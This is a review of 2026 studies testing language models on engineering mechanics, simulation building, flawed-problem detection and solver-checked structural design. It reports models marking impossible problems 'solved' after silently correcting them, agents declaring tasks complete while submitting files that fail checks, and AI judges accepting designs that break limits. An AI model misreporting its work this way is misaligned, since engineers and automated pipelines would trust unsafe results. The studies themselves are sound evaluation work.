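An error in the equation or the structural description is most dangerous when the software runs anyway. The best measurement of how often this happens comes from machines rather than buildings. Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, asked models to turn written descriptions of pendulums, cranks, vehicles and other mechanisms into working simulations. Their benchmark, or standard set of test problems, MecEng, has 50 tasks with rigid parts. They ran each task with 20 random sets of dimensions and masses, for 1,000 tests per model. A program then checked whether each simulation matched an expert's version in how the parts were connected, what properties they had and how they moved.

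Averaged over the eight best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 9.9% of the simulations failed to run and another 17.1% ran to the end but were wrong. The failed runs do little harm because the user sees an error message, whereas the wrong simulations show the user a plausible moving mechanism.

The same subtraction for other models in the results gives a pattern that the average hides:

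| Models | Fully correct | Ran but wrong | Share of all failures that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 open-weight models | 37.1% | 31.2% | 50% |
| Eight best open-weight models | 73.0% | 17.1% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0% | 12.9% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.4% | 8.3% | 97% |

Better models made fewer errors of both kinds, but the errors that the software reported disappeared first. With the two strongest models, nearly all failures went unreported by the software. Engineers who have learned from experience that bad AI input usually crashes the program can't expect the same from newer models.

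A simulation counted as wrong if any stored property differed from the expert's, even if the parts moved correctly. Counting only simulations that ran and whose parts moved differently from the expert's lowers the figure from 8.3% to 3.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 17.1% to 12.6% for the eight open-weight models. The pattern across models holds under both definitions.

The errors are ordinary. In one task, the model has to stand a flexible table on the ground by setting the position of the centre of its top. The correct height is the length of the legs plus half the thickness of the top. Many models used the leg length alone, which leaves the feet slightly below ground, though the simulation still runs. On tasks with flexible parts, like this one, Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 65.4%, and the six open-weight models that Gerstmayr and colleagues tried averaged 24.6%. These tasks require several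 correct steps in a row, and one wrong part was enough to fail the whole assembly.

Researchers have seen the same gap in other software. *SimuVerity* (2026) tested six AI agents on building models in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems and other dynamic systems. Of their attempts, 68.65% produced a model that ran, but only 47.85% produced one that qualified as an engineering implementation. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* reports that GPT-5.2 wrote valid commands for building frames but left out nodes that the structure needed.

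People also make such errors, and MecEng offers a rare comparison. When the best models failed a task, Gerstmayr and colleagues looked for the reason and sometimes found a fault in the expert's solution or the wording of the task. They report that the best model uncovered about as many human errors this way as it made itself on the rigid-body tasks. They corrected the answer key through independent recomputation, comparing the expert's solution with one a model had produced separately and investigating the disagreements.

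### Marks from other models

The most favourable result of 2026 comes from a test in which models both answered the questions and marked the answers. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) contains 57,750 questions across nine fields, from civil engineering to fire science. The questions range from definitions to design, at undergraduate, graduate and professional level. On a sample of more than 5,000, GPT-5 averaged 4.48 out of 5 and scored 2 or lower on only 0.1%. Its average dropped by only 0.06 between undergraduate and graduate questions. Design questions were the hardest for every model, and civil engineering was GPT-5's weakest field, at 4.36.

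GPT-5 Mini wrote the questions and the reference answers. Three small models from different companies then marked each new answer against the reference. Naser and colleagues acknowledge the risk in this but defend the method. They point out that an error in a reference answer affects every model alike and doesn't change the ranking. They also reason that if a reference were wrong, a strong model would give the right answer and lose marks for it. Because the leading models scored 3 or less on only 1.7% of the questions, they estimate that invented content spoils at most that share of the reference answers.

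The ranking argument is sound, but a ranking is of little use to someone who needs to know whether a foundation calculation is right. The 1.7% figure is less well supported, because it depends on strong models giving answers that differ from a bad reference, and their answers will not differ if they share the mistake. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 come from the same company, as does one of the three judges. If all of them made the same mistake about, say, the restraint of a beam, the answer would receive full marks. *ERI* describes the leading models' performance as "near-expert", but no engineers took the test for comparison, and the researchers list a human-verified subset of questions as future work.

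ERI is still decent evidence that GPT-5 knows the material, though it cannot establish how often the final number is right. Systematic failure on textbook questions would very probably have shown up among 5,000 of them, as it did for the smallest models, which scored 2 or lower on more than 10%.

### The same problem twice

A model's average score can hide whether it gives consistent results on the same problem. Suppose that two models each score 80% on ten problems. One always solves the same eight and fails the other two, while the other has an 80% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The first is easier to work with once its weak spots are known, but asking it again doesn't reveal its errors, because it repeats the same wrong answer, which looks like confirmation. The second can fail on any problem, but asking it three times helps. The chance that at least one of the three runs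 goes wrong is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and the disagreement between runs then warns the engineer.

In Dowell and Shajihan's test in STRUCTURE magazine, GPT-5 sometimes failed on a structure that it had solved in another attempt. They carried nothing over from one attempt to the next, and when an answer differed from their hand calculation, they reworked the problem by another hand method before concluding that ChatGPT was wrong. They attributed the variation to language models following a slightly different line of reasoning in each attempt. Their three attempts at each of five structures are enough to show that the variation exists, but far too few to estimate how often it occurs.

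EngDesign reports how consistently models solve the same task, though for older models. Guo and colleagues ran every task three times and divided the number of tasks a model passed all three times by the number it passed at least once. A perfectly consistent model would score 1. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 0.62, so it failed at least one of the three tries on 38% of the tasks it could solve. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.20. The weaker models lagged further behind in consistency than in average pass rate.

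Newer models can still vary from run to run on the same task. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 three times on all 26 tasks in *PhysDesignBench*, which tests agents on designing optical chips and similar devices. The overall score was stable, averaging 0.316 with a standard deviation of 0.011, but it did not show that results on some design tasks varied considerably between runs while the model failed others every time.

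Users can reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. In MecEng, one small model solved 54% of the tasks at temperature 0 and 42% at temperature 1, while two others barely changed. A low temperature makes it more likely that a colleague who repeats the request will get the same answer, which is useful for record-keeping, but that answer can still be wrong. On its worst overhanging beam, Llama was wrong in more than nine runs out of ten, so an engineer who took the most common answer might well have taken a wrong one.

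### Reliable aid or unfit for use?

The researchers who ran these tests draw conclusions that sound incompatible. Naser and colleagues say that leading models "can serve as reliable supplementary tools" for engineering reasoning. Kodathala and Vunnam call the errors in direct answers unacceptable for virtually any engineering design. The eight-beam study concludes that its model was not reliable enough for engineering. The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) published equally wary guidance in June 2025, advising engineers to tell a model not to perform the calculations and to have a person do them instead.

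Comparing scores across these tests settles little, because too much differs between them. Comparisons inside a single test are more informative, since most other things stay fixed:

- **Tools.** Llama went from failing nine times in ten on its worst beam to over 99% on the whole set when it wrote code for a solver.
- **Model.** On the same EngDesign tasks, GPT-4o passed 16% and o3 passed 34%.
- **Problem.** Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.4% of the MecEng tasks with rigid parts and 65.4% of those with flexible ones.

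Any of these changes can turn a poor score into a respectable one, or the reverse. The most negative findings come from tests in which the model worked without a solver, and the least negative comes from written questions that other models marked.

The two sides also differ less in their practical advice than in their tone. The favourable verdict supports only "supplementary" use of AI. Naser and colleagues state that ERI scores cannot support a claim of code compliance or safety certification and do not replace expert review. Dowell and Shajihan, who saw GPT-5 fail repeatedly, still recommend using AI, for example to prepare input for established analysis programs while the engineer verifies the materials, supports and load combinations.

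Doubts about whether models can calculate correctly are now largely out of date for fully specified standard problems. By October 2026, four models could solve all 52 of the standard problems in a study of paired problems. But a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model that fails one problem in 20 would still get all 52 right about 7% of the time. The chance of at least one error also grows quickly over a whole project. If a model is right 91.4% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.8 was with rigid parts, and its errors are independent, the chance that 20 calculations are all right is 0.914²⁰, or about 17%. Such a set of calculations may be useful as a first draft, but nobody should build from it without checking it.

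### What textbook problems leave out

A textbook problem gives the loads and supports, includes everything else needed for the answer, and seldom leaves the choice of design code open. On a real job, engineers spend much of their time working these things out.

Researchers have tested AI's handling of drawings most directly. Culleton and Chang (2026), in *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability*, had ChatGPT-5 generate 25 statics questions, all of which it could answer in text form. When they redrew the questions as diagrams, its score fell to 68%, and when they also changed the numbers, it fell to 60%. They attribute the drop mainly to multi-step reasoning rather than poor image recognition. But ChatGPT-5 had solved every multi-step question in text form, so the diagrams must have contributed to the drop, perhaps by making it harder to carry a dimension correctly from one step to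 the next. Dowell and Shajihan, by contrast, found that GPT-5 read all their drawings correctly, even hand sketches. Both test sets were small and used clean drawings of single structures. Drawings for a real project run to many sheets, which may contradict each other.

Tests from the autumn of 2026 come closer to real design work, and their scores are much lower. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models in 26 professional engineering programs, on tasks that included building a model from reference drawings. The best AI model scored 44.7 out of 100. When a task required passing work from one program to another, only 3.6% of the runs succeeded. Part of the difficulty was operating the software, and all the AI models did worse with a mouse and screen than with typed commands. More worryingly, most of the failed runs either hit the step limit or ended with the AI model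 declaring the task complete and handing over files that did not pass the checks.

*PhysDesignBench* tested still newer models and gave them feedback from a simulator as they worked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced valid designs, meaning ones that obeyed the manufacturing rules and physical limits, on all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two of them met their performance targets. No model passed more than five of the 26 tasks overall. The targets for the open-ended tasks may have been ambitious, since the experts' own reference designs only had to be valid. That explanation does not apply to the other ten tasks, in which the models had to match devices that researchers had already built or simulated and published. No model passed more than three of those. The 16 valid designs are more encouraging for safety, because a valid design that misses its performance target is less likely to be dangerous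 than an invalid one. But the models had an automatic checker to help them produce valid designs, and GPT-6 Astra used it about 25 times per task.

These tests contain almost no incomplete briefs, because the researchers deliberately excluded them. Guo and colleagues used a model to flag tasks with missing details, then had the contributors fill the gaps. Gerstmayr and colleagues made their part descriptions complete and unambiguous so that each would have a single correct answer. These decisions make marking fair, but they also remove the situation in which an engineer most needs to stop and ask for information. Naser and colleagues acknowledge that their questions probably contain too many clean problem statements and too few of the messy constraints found in practice.

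The choice of design code also gets little attention. ERI includes questions about codes and standards, and gives models credit for noting that the answer depends on the country and the edition. But its reference answers reflect GPT-5 Mini's training up to a certain date, and the researchers warn that some may cite superseded rules. A model that applied the current edition could then score lower than one that applied the old edition.

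The last of the floor beam errors, treating a room for large gatherings as an office, could not occur in a test of this kind, because the problem would state the room's use as a fact. A model that took 2.5 kN/m² from the right clause would receive full marks.

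## Tests with deliberately flawed problems

Unlike a textbook problem, a real brief can contain contradictions, such as a site measurement that disagrees with the drawings, or require something that no structure could do. The engineer should then object instead of producing a number. To test whether models do the same, researchers add flaws to sound problems and count how often the models object.

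A load of 50 kN/m turns the floor beam from the worked example into an impossible problem. The beam's bending capacity is 315 kNm, and an even load of about 39.4 kN/m produces that moment at mid-span. In the usual theory, the steel there has then yielded through its full depth, and the beam folds. Under 50 kN/m it cannot come to rest, so a question about its deflection has no answer. The formulas still return numbers, such as 400 kNm from wL²/8, and a linear solver would give the same moment.

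### Earlier tests

Most of the early tests used mathematics. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, put contradictions and wrong steps into 1,200 problems and gave them to 15 models. Without a hint, the models pointed out between 4% and 41% of the flaws. When prompted to check for errors, they found 54% to 78%. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested whether models would try to prove 504 false theorems.

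*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap in science and engineering. Four older models were given 1,000 faulty questions collected from students. They objected to 10% to 35% of the questions when simply asked to answer them, but said that 75% to 95% had a problem when asked whether there was one. One question included the false claim that quenching and tempering, two different heat treatments for metals, were the same, then asked about enthalpy in metalworking. GPT-4 answered the part about enthalpy and ignored the false claim.

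Every question in that test was faulty, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. A test also needs sound versions of the same problems to show whether a model can tell them from the faulty ones.

### Thirty pairs of mechanics problems

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, built such pairs for engineering mechanics. Each of their 30 pairs consists of a solvable problem and its flawed twin, a copy with one datum or assumption changed so that the stated situation is impossible. The pairs come from five families:

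- A steel beam over two spans, with a load greater than the one at which it collapses.
- A beam on a bed that can push but not pull, with a gauge reading that contradicts the mechanics.
- A curved strip that should snap from one shape to another but is too flat to do so.
- A turbine disk in a spin test faster than the speed at which it bursts.
- A disk shrunk onto a shaft, which the problem describes as still tight after a spin test that loosened it.

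Yang and Wang solved every problem with two independent numerical methods and kept it only if the two agreed to one part in a million on every numerical answer. The analysis program OpenSees also confirmed every planted flaw in the first three families. These checks are worthwhile because Gerstmayr and colleagues found mistakes in their own experts' solutions.

They gave the problems to 14 models without warning them that any might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or if a required answer was missing.

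In one pair from the second family, the beam is 7.8 metres long and carries 130 kN at 3.7 metres from its left end and 510 kN at 6.2 metres. The combined load acts 5.7 metres from the left end, 1.8 metres to the right of the beam's centre. A stiff beam on such a bed starts to lift at one end once the combined load is more than a sixth of the beam's length from the centre, here 1.3 metres, so the left end should rise. The full calculation, which allows for bending, shows the leftmost 2.15 metres of the beam lifting off the bed and the end rising 3.49 mm. The two versions of the problem differ only in the dial gauge reading at that end, which is 3.49 mm upward in the solvable version and 2.84 mm downward in the flawed one.

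Four models dealt with the flawed twin in four different ways:

- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported "cannot solve" and explained that the end should rise by about 3.49 mm, which contradicts the gauge.
- Anthropic's Fable 5.1 pointed out the same conflict, set the gauge reading aside, gave the correct solution for the lifted beam and reported "solved".
- Anthropic's Sonnet 5 wrote that the reading "directly confirms the left end remains in contact", and gave numbers for a beam touching the bed along its whole length.
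- Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 accepted the 2.84 mm without comment and built its answer on it.

The last three all reported "solved", but only Fable 5.1's numbers describe a position the beam could actually be in.

### Good solvers that accept flaws

Yang and Wang measured ordinary solving ability separately. Thirteen of the models tried 52 standard problems, and Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra solved them all. The 25 harder problems, from the same five families as the pairs, spread the models much further apart:

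| Model | Harder problems solved (of 25) | Flawed twins rejected (of 30) | Solvable twins wrongly rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23 | 29 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 30 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
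| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | 3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Better solvers generally rejected more flaws, but there were large exceptions. Opus 4.8 solved three more of the harder problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected only 7 flaws to GPT-5.5's 28, a gap that accuracy scores would not have revealed. Weakness in mechanics does not explain Opus 4.8's result, because it solved 25 of the 30 solvable twins but rejected only 5 of the flawed counterparts to those 25.

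The last column shows why the solvable twins are needed. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems, but it also rejected 14 sound ones. Each time, its only stated reason was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

Five problem families provide limited evidence for comparing models. Yang and Wang chose them partly because Sonnet 5 had failed on trial problems of the same kinds, so this selection partly explains its low scores.

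The strongest models were worse at catching flaws in simpler problems. Yang and Wang also planted flaws such as missing or contradictory data in 20 standard problems, each on a single topic. The seven best solvers in the table rejected 94% of the flaws in the harder pairs but only 69% of those in the standard problems. In 25 of their 43 misses on the standard problems, the reply showed no sign that the model had examined the flaw. This happened in none of their 13 misses on the harder pairs. The two sets contained different kinds of flaws, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support checking routine calculations less.

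### The flaw in the text and "solved" in the status

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 received 90 flawed problems between them and failed to reject 12. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, but in 11 it then answered a corrected version and reported the original as "solved".

In eight of the 11 corrections, the models disregarded the gauge. In two others, Opus 5 was given a load that the two-span beam could not carry and answered for the collapse load instead. In the last, Fable 5.1 treated the supposedly tight disk as loose. The twelfth reply was wrong because Opus 5 combined the bending moments at collapse with a load that the beam could never reach, so the resulting number describes no possible state of the beam.

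AI models classified these replies without knowing which model had written them, and no human expert checked the labels. For the 11 corrections, however, Yang and Wang also found that the returned numbers matched those of the corrected problems, so this finding is firmer than one based on the labels alone.

Whether such a reply is a failure depends on who uses it. An engineer who reads Fable 5.1's text learns that the gauge disagrees with the calculation and can investigate. Many human colleagues would have answered the same way, since gauges get knocked or misread. But the model had no evidence that the gauge was at fault. On a real site, the reading might be right and the description wrong, because a load is somewhere else or the ground behaves differently than assumed. The reading would then be the most valuable fact in the brief, and someone should investigate it before anyone uses the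 numbers.

The collapse problem is worse in this respect, because the question was about a load that the beam cannot carry and the numbers in the reply are for a smaller load.

In all of these cases, software that reads only the status receives "solved" and passes the numbers to the next step without a warning. In 6 of the 11 replies, the model mentioned the correction in a separate field meant for giving a reason. In the other 5, it explained the correction only in the running text, which an automated system may never show to anyone.

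Older models were more likely to overlook the flaw. Haiku 4.5 did not examine it in 21 of its 30 flawed problems. In 14 of 30, Sonnet 5 made a calculation that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, but in 5 of those 8 it still gave numbers for the impossible state. Even an engineer who read the text in those 5 cases would have had no usable answer.

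### The same model a day later

Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in three runs. When Yang and Wang ran the same prompts again about a day after the first round of tests, it rejected only 12, though it still solved 28 of the 30 sound versions, compared with 29 before. Opus 4.8, which had looked far worse than Opus 5, rejected 9 this time, so the gap between the two versions almost disappeared. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 27, compared with 28 before.

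Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed Opus 5 without renaming it or whether the model's results vary more than three runs had shown. A design office would be in the same position. It could test a model carefully, approve it, and have it perform noticeably differently as a checker the next day, without warning. A test of solving ability would not have revealed the change either.

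The same retest showed how much depends on the form that the model has to fill in. In half of the runs, Yang and Wang replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model to name the type of defect and give a reason. They did not tell it to look for flaws. In the table, the number before each arrow is for "cannot solve" and the number after it is for "flawed":

| Model | Flawed twins rejected | Solvable twins solved | Pairs with both right |
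|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Rejection rose to nearly 100%. One likely reason is that "cannot solve" sounds like an admission of inability, which does not fit a model that has done the mechanics and found a contradiction. But the new form also seems to have prompted models to check for flaws, as well as to report the ones they found. Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses, and with the new form it rejected all 30.

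However, three of the four models solved fewer of the sound problems after the change, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 began to reject a few of them. The drops are only four or five problems per model, so some of this may be chance. The change only helped Opus 5, while Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected most flaws, did worse by one pair. An office that adopts such a form should therefore test it on sound problems too.

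### Asking only whether the design is possible

Later in October 2026, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, followed up on two of the families, the two-span beam and the turbine disk. They had noticed that in their first set of pairs, the changed value alone, such as an unusually high load, was almost enough to tell the flawed problems from the sound ones. In the new set, they set loads and speeds 0.01% to 30% above or below the limit, and the value alone no longer showed which problems were flawed.

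In separate questions, the researchers also asked the models to calculate the limit itself. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so with typical errors of 0.014% or less. But of 20 impossible beams, Opus 5 rejected one, Opus 4.8 none and Gemini 3.8 Flash two. The beams they accepted included some loaded 10% to 30% beyond collapse, an excess too large for their calculation errors to explain.

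The beam has a stronger section in one span than in the other, and the original text did not say which section governs at the support where they meet. Standard theory uses the weaker one, but most of the "impossible" beams could carry their loads if the stronger one governed. To remove this possible ambiguity, Yang and Wang added the standard rule to the text. Opus 5 still rejected the load in only 5 of 20 replies, and 13 of the 15 replies that accepted the load also included a statement that it was too high.

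The most useful result came when Yang and Wang gave the models a new set of designs and asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 it received, and neither rejected a sound one. When they asked Opus 5 for full answers to the same 40 impossible designs, it accepted 21.

Other remedies were less dependable. Giving each answer its own status raised Opus 5's rejections from 3 to 14 of 20 on the original beams, but did not help consistently on new designs. The first study had left open whether running code would help, since its models had no tools. When two models were later given a Python tool, it made no detectable difference. In 22 of the 28 impossible problems that Opus 5 accepted with the tool, its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed, so at least for Opus 5, the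 problem was not inaccurate arithmetic.

The newest models did much better. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each rejected all 70 impossible beams and disks in the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra rejected 69, and none of the three rejected a sound problem. If that holds for other kinds of structure, models may soon report the flaws they notice in problems like these. But both studies used short written problems without drawings, and each flaw contradicted something else in the text or the laws of mechanics. The improvement would not help with wrong inputs that contradict neither, such as the wrong building use in the floor beam example.

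### Why models answer anyway

One explanation lies in how developers score models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p then expects p points from answering and none from declining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering is worth

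p − L(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of nine points, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

Yang and Wang put this penalty into their prompt. On the 18 impossible disks, Opus 4.8's rejections rose from 5 to 18 and Opus 5's from 9 to 18, and neither model rejected a sound disk. But with the penalty, Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 sound beams. The prompt also reminded the models that they could decline, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

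The scoring argument only partly explains the engineering results. It explains why an unsure model guesses, but Opus 5 had often worked out that the load was too high. A broader habit of always giving an answer seems more likely, and developers could easily train it by accident, since nearly every problem in such tests has an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. Across 20 sets of questions, training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse on average at declining unanswerable questions.

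Smaller models show the same gap between noticing a flaw and declining to answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, interrupted five of them partway through unanswerable mathematics problems. The models could often explain what was wrong, even with problems that they answered or never finished when left uninterrupted. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the gap in a Qwen3 model that they had trained on questions with missing information. The model recognised that information was missing in 78% of such questions but declined to answer only 64%. They almost closed the gap by training models to decide first whether a question could be answered, and to stop if it could not. A design office cannot retrain a commercial model, but it can ask separately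 whether the problem can be solved before it requests the calculation.

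## Experiments on who decides that a design passes

A model may calculate that a load is too high and still report the problem as "solved", so many researchers no longer let the model decide whether a design passes. The model reads the brief and proposes a design, a solver computes how the structure responds, and an ordinary program compares the response with the limits in the design code. Fluent wording doesn't affect the program's result, but the result can be wrong if the program's rules or the structure it receives are wrong.

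### How the loop works

The model first turns the brief into a description that a solver can use, with spans, supports, materials, loads and trial sizes for the parts. The solver calculates the demands. The checking program then works out a margin for every limit it contains:

margin = (limit − demand) / limit

A design with a positive margin has some reserve, and one with a negative margin fails. Where the code sets a minimum, such as a lowest permitted natural frequency, the program reverses the sign. The lowest margin decides whether the design passes, so a large reserve in bending cannot make up for too much deflection.

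The floor beam from the worked example has a bending capacity of 315 kNm and a deflection limit of 22.2 mm. As an office floor it has margins of (315 − 160) / 315 = 0.49 in bending and (22.2 − 16.2) / 22.2 = 0.27 in deflection, so it passes. With a crowd load of 5 kN/m² the margins fall to 0.11 and −0.46, so it fails. The program then sends the model the limit that the beam exceeds and the amount, the model proposes a change such as a deeper section, and the solver runs again. This continues until no margin is negative or the allowed attempts run out.

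Neither margin accounts for lateral-torsional buckling. If the floor does not hold the top of the beam, the resistance is at most 71 kNm against a demand of 160 kNm, a margin of −1.25. A program that does not check for this buckling will report a worst margin of 0.27 and accept the beam every time.

Someone has to turn each clause into a rule that a computer can apply. Models now help with this too, and *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* lists a system in which a specially trained model writes compliance scripts. If the model misinterprets a clause, the script applies the wrong rule to every design while its results still look objective, so the script needs as much checking as a design does.

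### Forty-four small structures

The rise in compliance from 56.8% to 98.6% mentioned earlier comes from *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, which a team at Fuzhou University published in August 2026. The framework's loop has three layers of verification.

The lowest layer tests the solver on ten standard cases, two for each of five structure types. The team required the results to agree within 1% with textbook solutions where these exist, and otherwise within 2% or 3% with separate models in the commercial program ANSYS.

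The middle layer checks the description of the structure. A program confirms that the description contains nodes, at least one restraint and correctly applied loads, and the user then has to confirm a drawing. A beam with clamped ends and one on simple supports both pass the restraint test, so the user has to spot a wrong support in the drawing. In the experiments, a script gave the default answers in place of the user.

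The top layer compares the results with code limits, including those on deflection (1/250 of the span for simply supported beams and trusses, 1/200 for cantilevers, and 1/300 for continuous beams and frames), stress relative to material strength, and the slenderness of truss members in compression. The paper does not list lateral-torsional buckling among the checks. It describes two-dimensional structures under static load, so it also leaves out how a building responds to an earthquake over time.

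When a design fails, the model receives an instruction that states by how much. In the paper's example, the deflection is 21% over the limit, and the model is told to increase the depth of the section or raise the grade of the material. For a steel beam, raising the grade would not reduce the deflection, because stronger grades of steel are no stiffer. Such advice does not let a failing design pass, because the solver recalculates the deflection and the design keeps failing until it is stiff enough.

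The team ran each of 44 cases ten times with the loop and ten times without it:

| Structure | Cases | Compliant without the loop | Compliant with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beams | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilevers | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beams | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Trusses | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frames | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |

The overall figure of 56.8% therefore depends heavily on how many easy beams the test set included. With only trusses and frames, it would have been zero. The result for the loop is more robust. A single prompt, a single agent with tools and a team of five agents all scored 56.8%, so adding agents did not raise the score until the solver's results went back to the model.

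About six of the 440 runs with the loop failed, all of them on frames. The loop can change the sizes of the parts but not their layout, which was the problem in these frames. The system marked the designs as failed and listed the limits they broke, as an engineer would want.

The same program guided the repairs and measured compliance, so the 98.6% figure shows that the loop can satisfy its own checks. The team only partly addresses this weakness. The loop also cut material use by 5.8% on average, and the lowest safety factor in each design fell from an average of about 10.4 to 6.7. That is good engineering if the program contains every relevant rule, but if one is missing, the loop may remove the surplus material that had made up for the omission.

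### Whole buildings

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied a loop to whole buildings and added checks withheld from the loop. Its benchmark contains 3,577 buildings under six families of design codes, from China, Europe, the United States, Japan, India and New Zealand.

Their system, PE-Loop ("physics engine in the loop"), gives the model little freedom. The model reads the brief and chooses a starting layout, for example with or without a concrete core. A program then searches 45 column sizes, from 0.30 to 2.50 metres, for the smallest that works with this layout. It tries the largest first and, if that passes, halves the range of sizes up to six times, then confirms the answer with another solver run. The method assumes that a thicker column never makes the worst margin worse. If this is false, the confirmation run still guarantees a design that passes the program's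 checks, but a smaller column might have been enough.

If even the largest column fails, the model receives the list of broken limits and chooses one change. It can add a core or a wall, reshape the core, switch to another way of resisting sideways loads, or adjust the beams, concrete grade and column taper. After three such changes or 15 solver runs, PE-Loop reports that it has found no acceptable design.

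Jiang and colleagues compared PE-Loop with four general-purpose agents that write and run code: Codex, Claude Code, Openclaw and DeepSeek Harness. They ran all five systems on the same four models. The general-purpose agents could call the same solver and checking program as PE-Loop, also up to 15 times, but decided for themselves when to stop and what to submit.

Only 130 of the 3,577 buildings count towards the main scores. The researchers selected 260 for the experiment, since running everything on all of them would have cost too much. In 110 of these, it is enough to change the sizes of the parts, and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash every system solved at least 93% of them. Another 20 are more than 250 metres tall, and no system solved any. The remaining 130 need an extra core or wall, and only they separated the systems. Each system tried them three times, with these results for PE-Loop and Claude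 Code:

| Model | PE-Loop, program's checks | PE-Loop, all checks | Claude Code, program's checks | Claude Code, all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.3% | 35.6% | 83.9% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77.4% | 23.6% | 56.2% | 12.8% |
| GLM 5.2 Fast | 76.9% | 27.2% | 86.9% | 29.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.1% | 28.2% | 54.1% | 18.2% |

The program's checks are the ones inside the loop. "All checks" means these plus a simulated earthquake, a simulated windstorm and a rule about beam proportions.

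On the program's checks, PE-Loop scores between 77% and 91% whichever model it uses, while Codex ranges from 14% to 83%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to who decides that a design passes. The other agents judge their own work, so their results depend on the quality of the model. That explains part of the difference, but some of the low scores came from agents running out of time. With Kimi K3, Openclaw reached its 30-minute limit on 93% of its attempts and DeepSeek Harness on 74%. With GLM 5.2 Fast, three of the four agents that judged their own work beat PE-Loop on the program's checks.

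The language model contributes less than one might expect. On a separate set of 59 easier buildings, an exhaustive search without any language model found acceptable designs in 98.3% of cases, the same rate as PE-Loop. PE-Loop needed only a little over half as many solver runs, and its designs performed much better in the simulated wind, but they used 5.7% more concrete.

### An AI judge in place of the solver

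The best-known result of *Vibe Building* comes from a smaller experiment, in which PE-Loop attempted 60 of the 130 harder buildings three times each with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers chose the 60 buildings before any run. They then repeated the experiment, changing it only by having an AI judge decide whether each design passed. The judge received the brief, the code limits and the design's dimensions, but no solver output.

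| Who decides | Designs accepted | Designs that really passed | False share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program with solver | 77.78% | 77.78% | 0% |
| AI judge, same model | 49.44% | 20.56% | 58.43% |
| AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.00% | 17.22% | 56.94% |

The first AI judge accepted 89 of 180 designs, and 52 of those broke at least one limit. The stronger judge accepted fewer designs, but almost the same share of its acceptances were false, and the process took about three times as long as with the solver. Both judges are DeepSeek models and may miss the same errors, so a judge from another company might do better.

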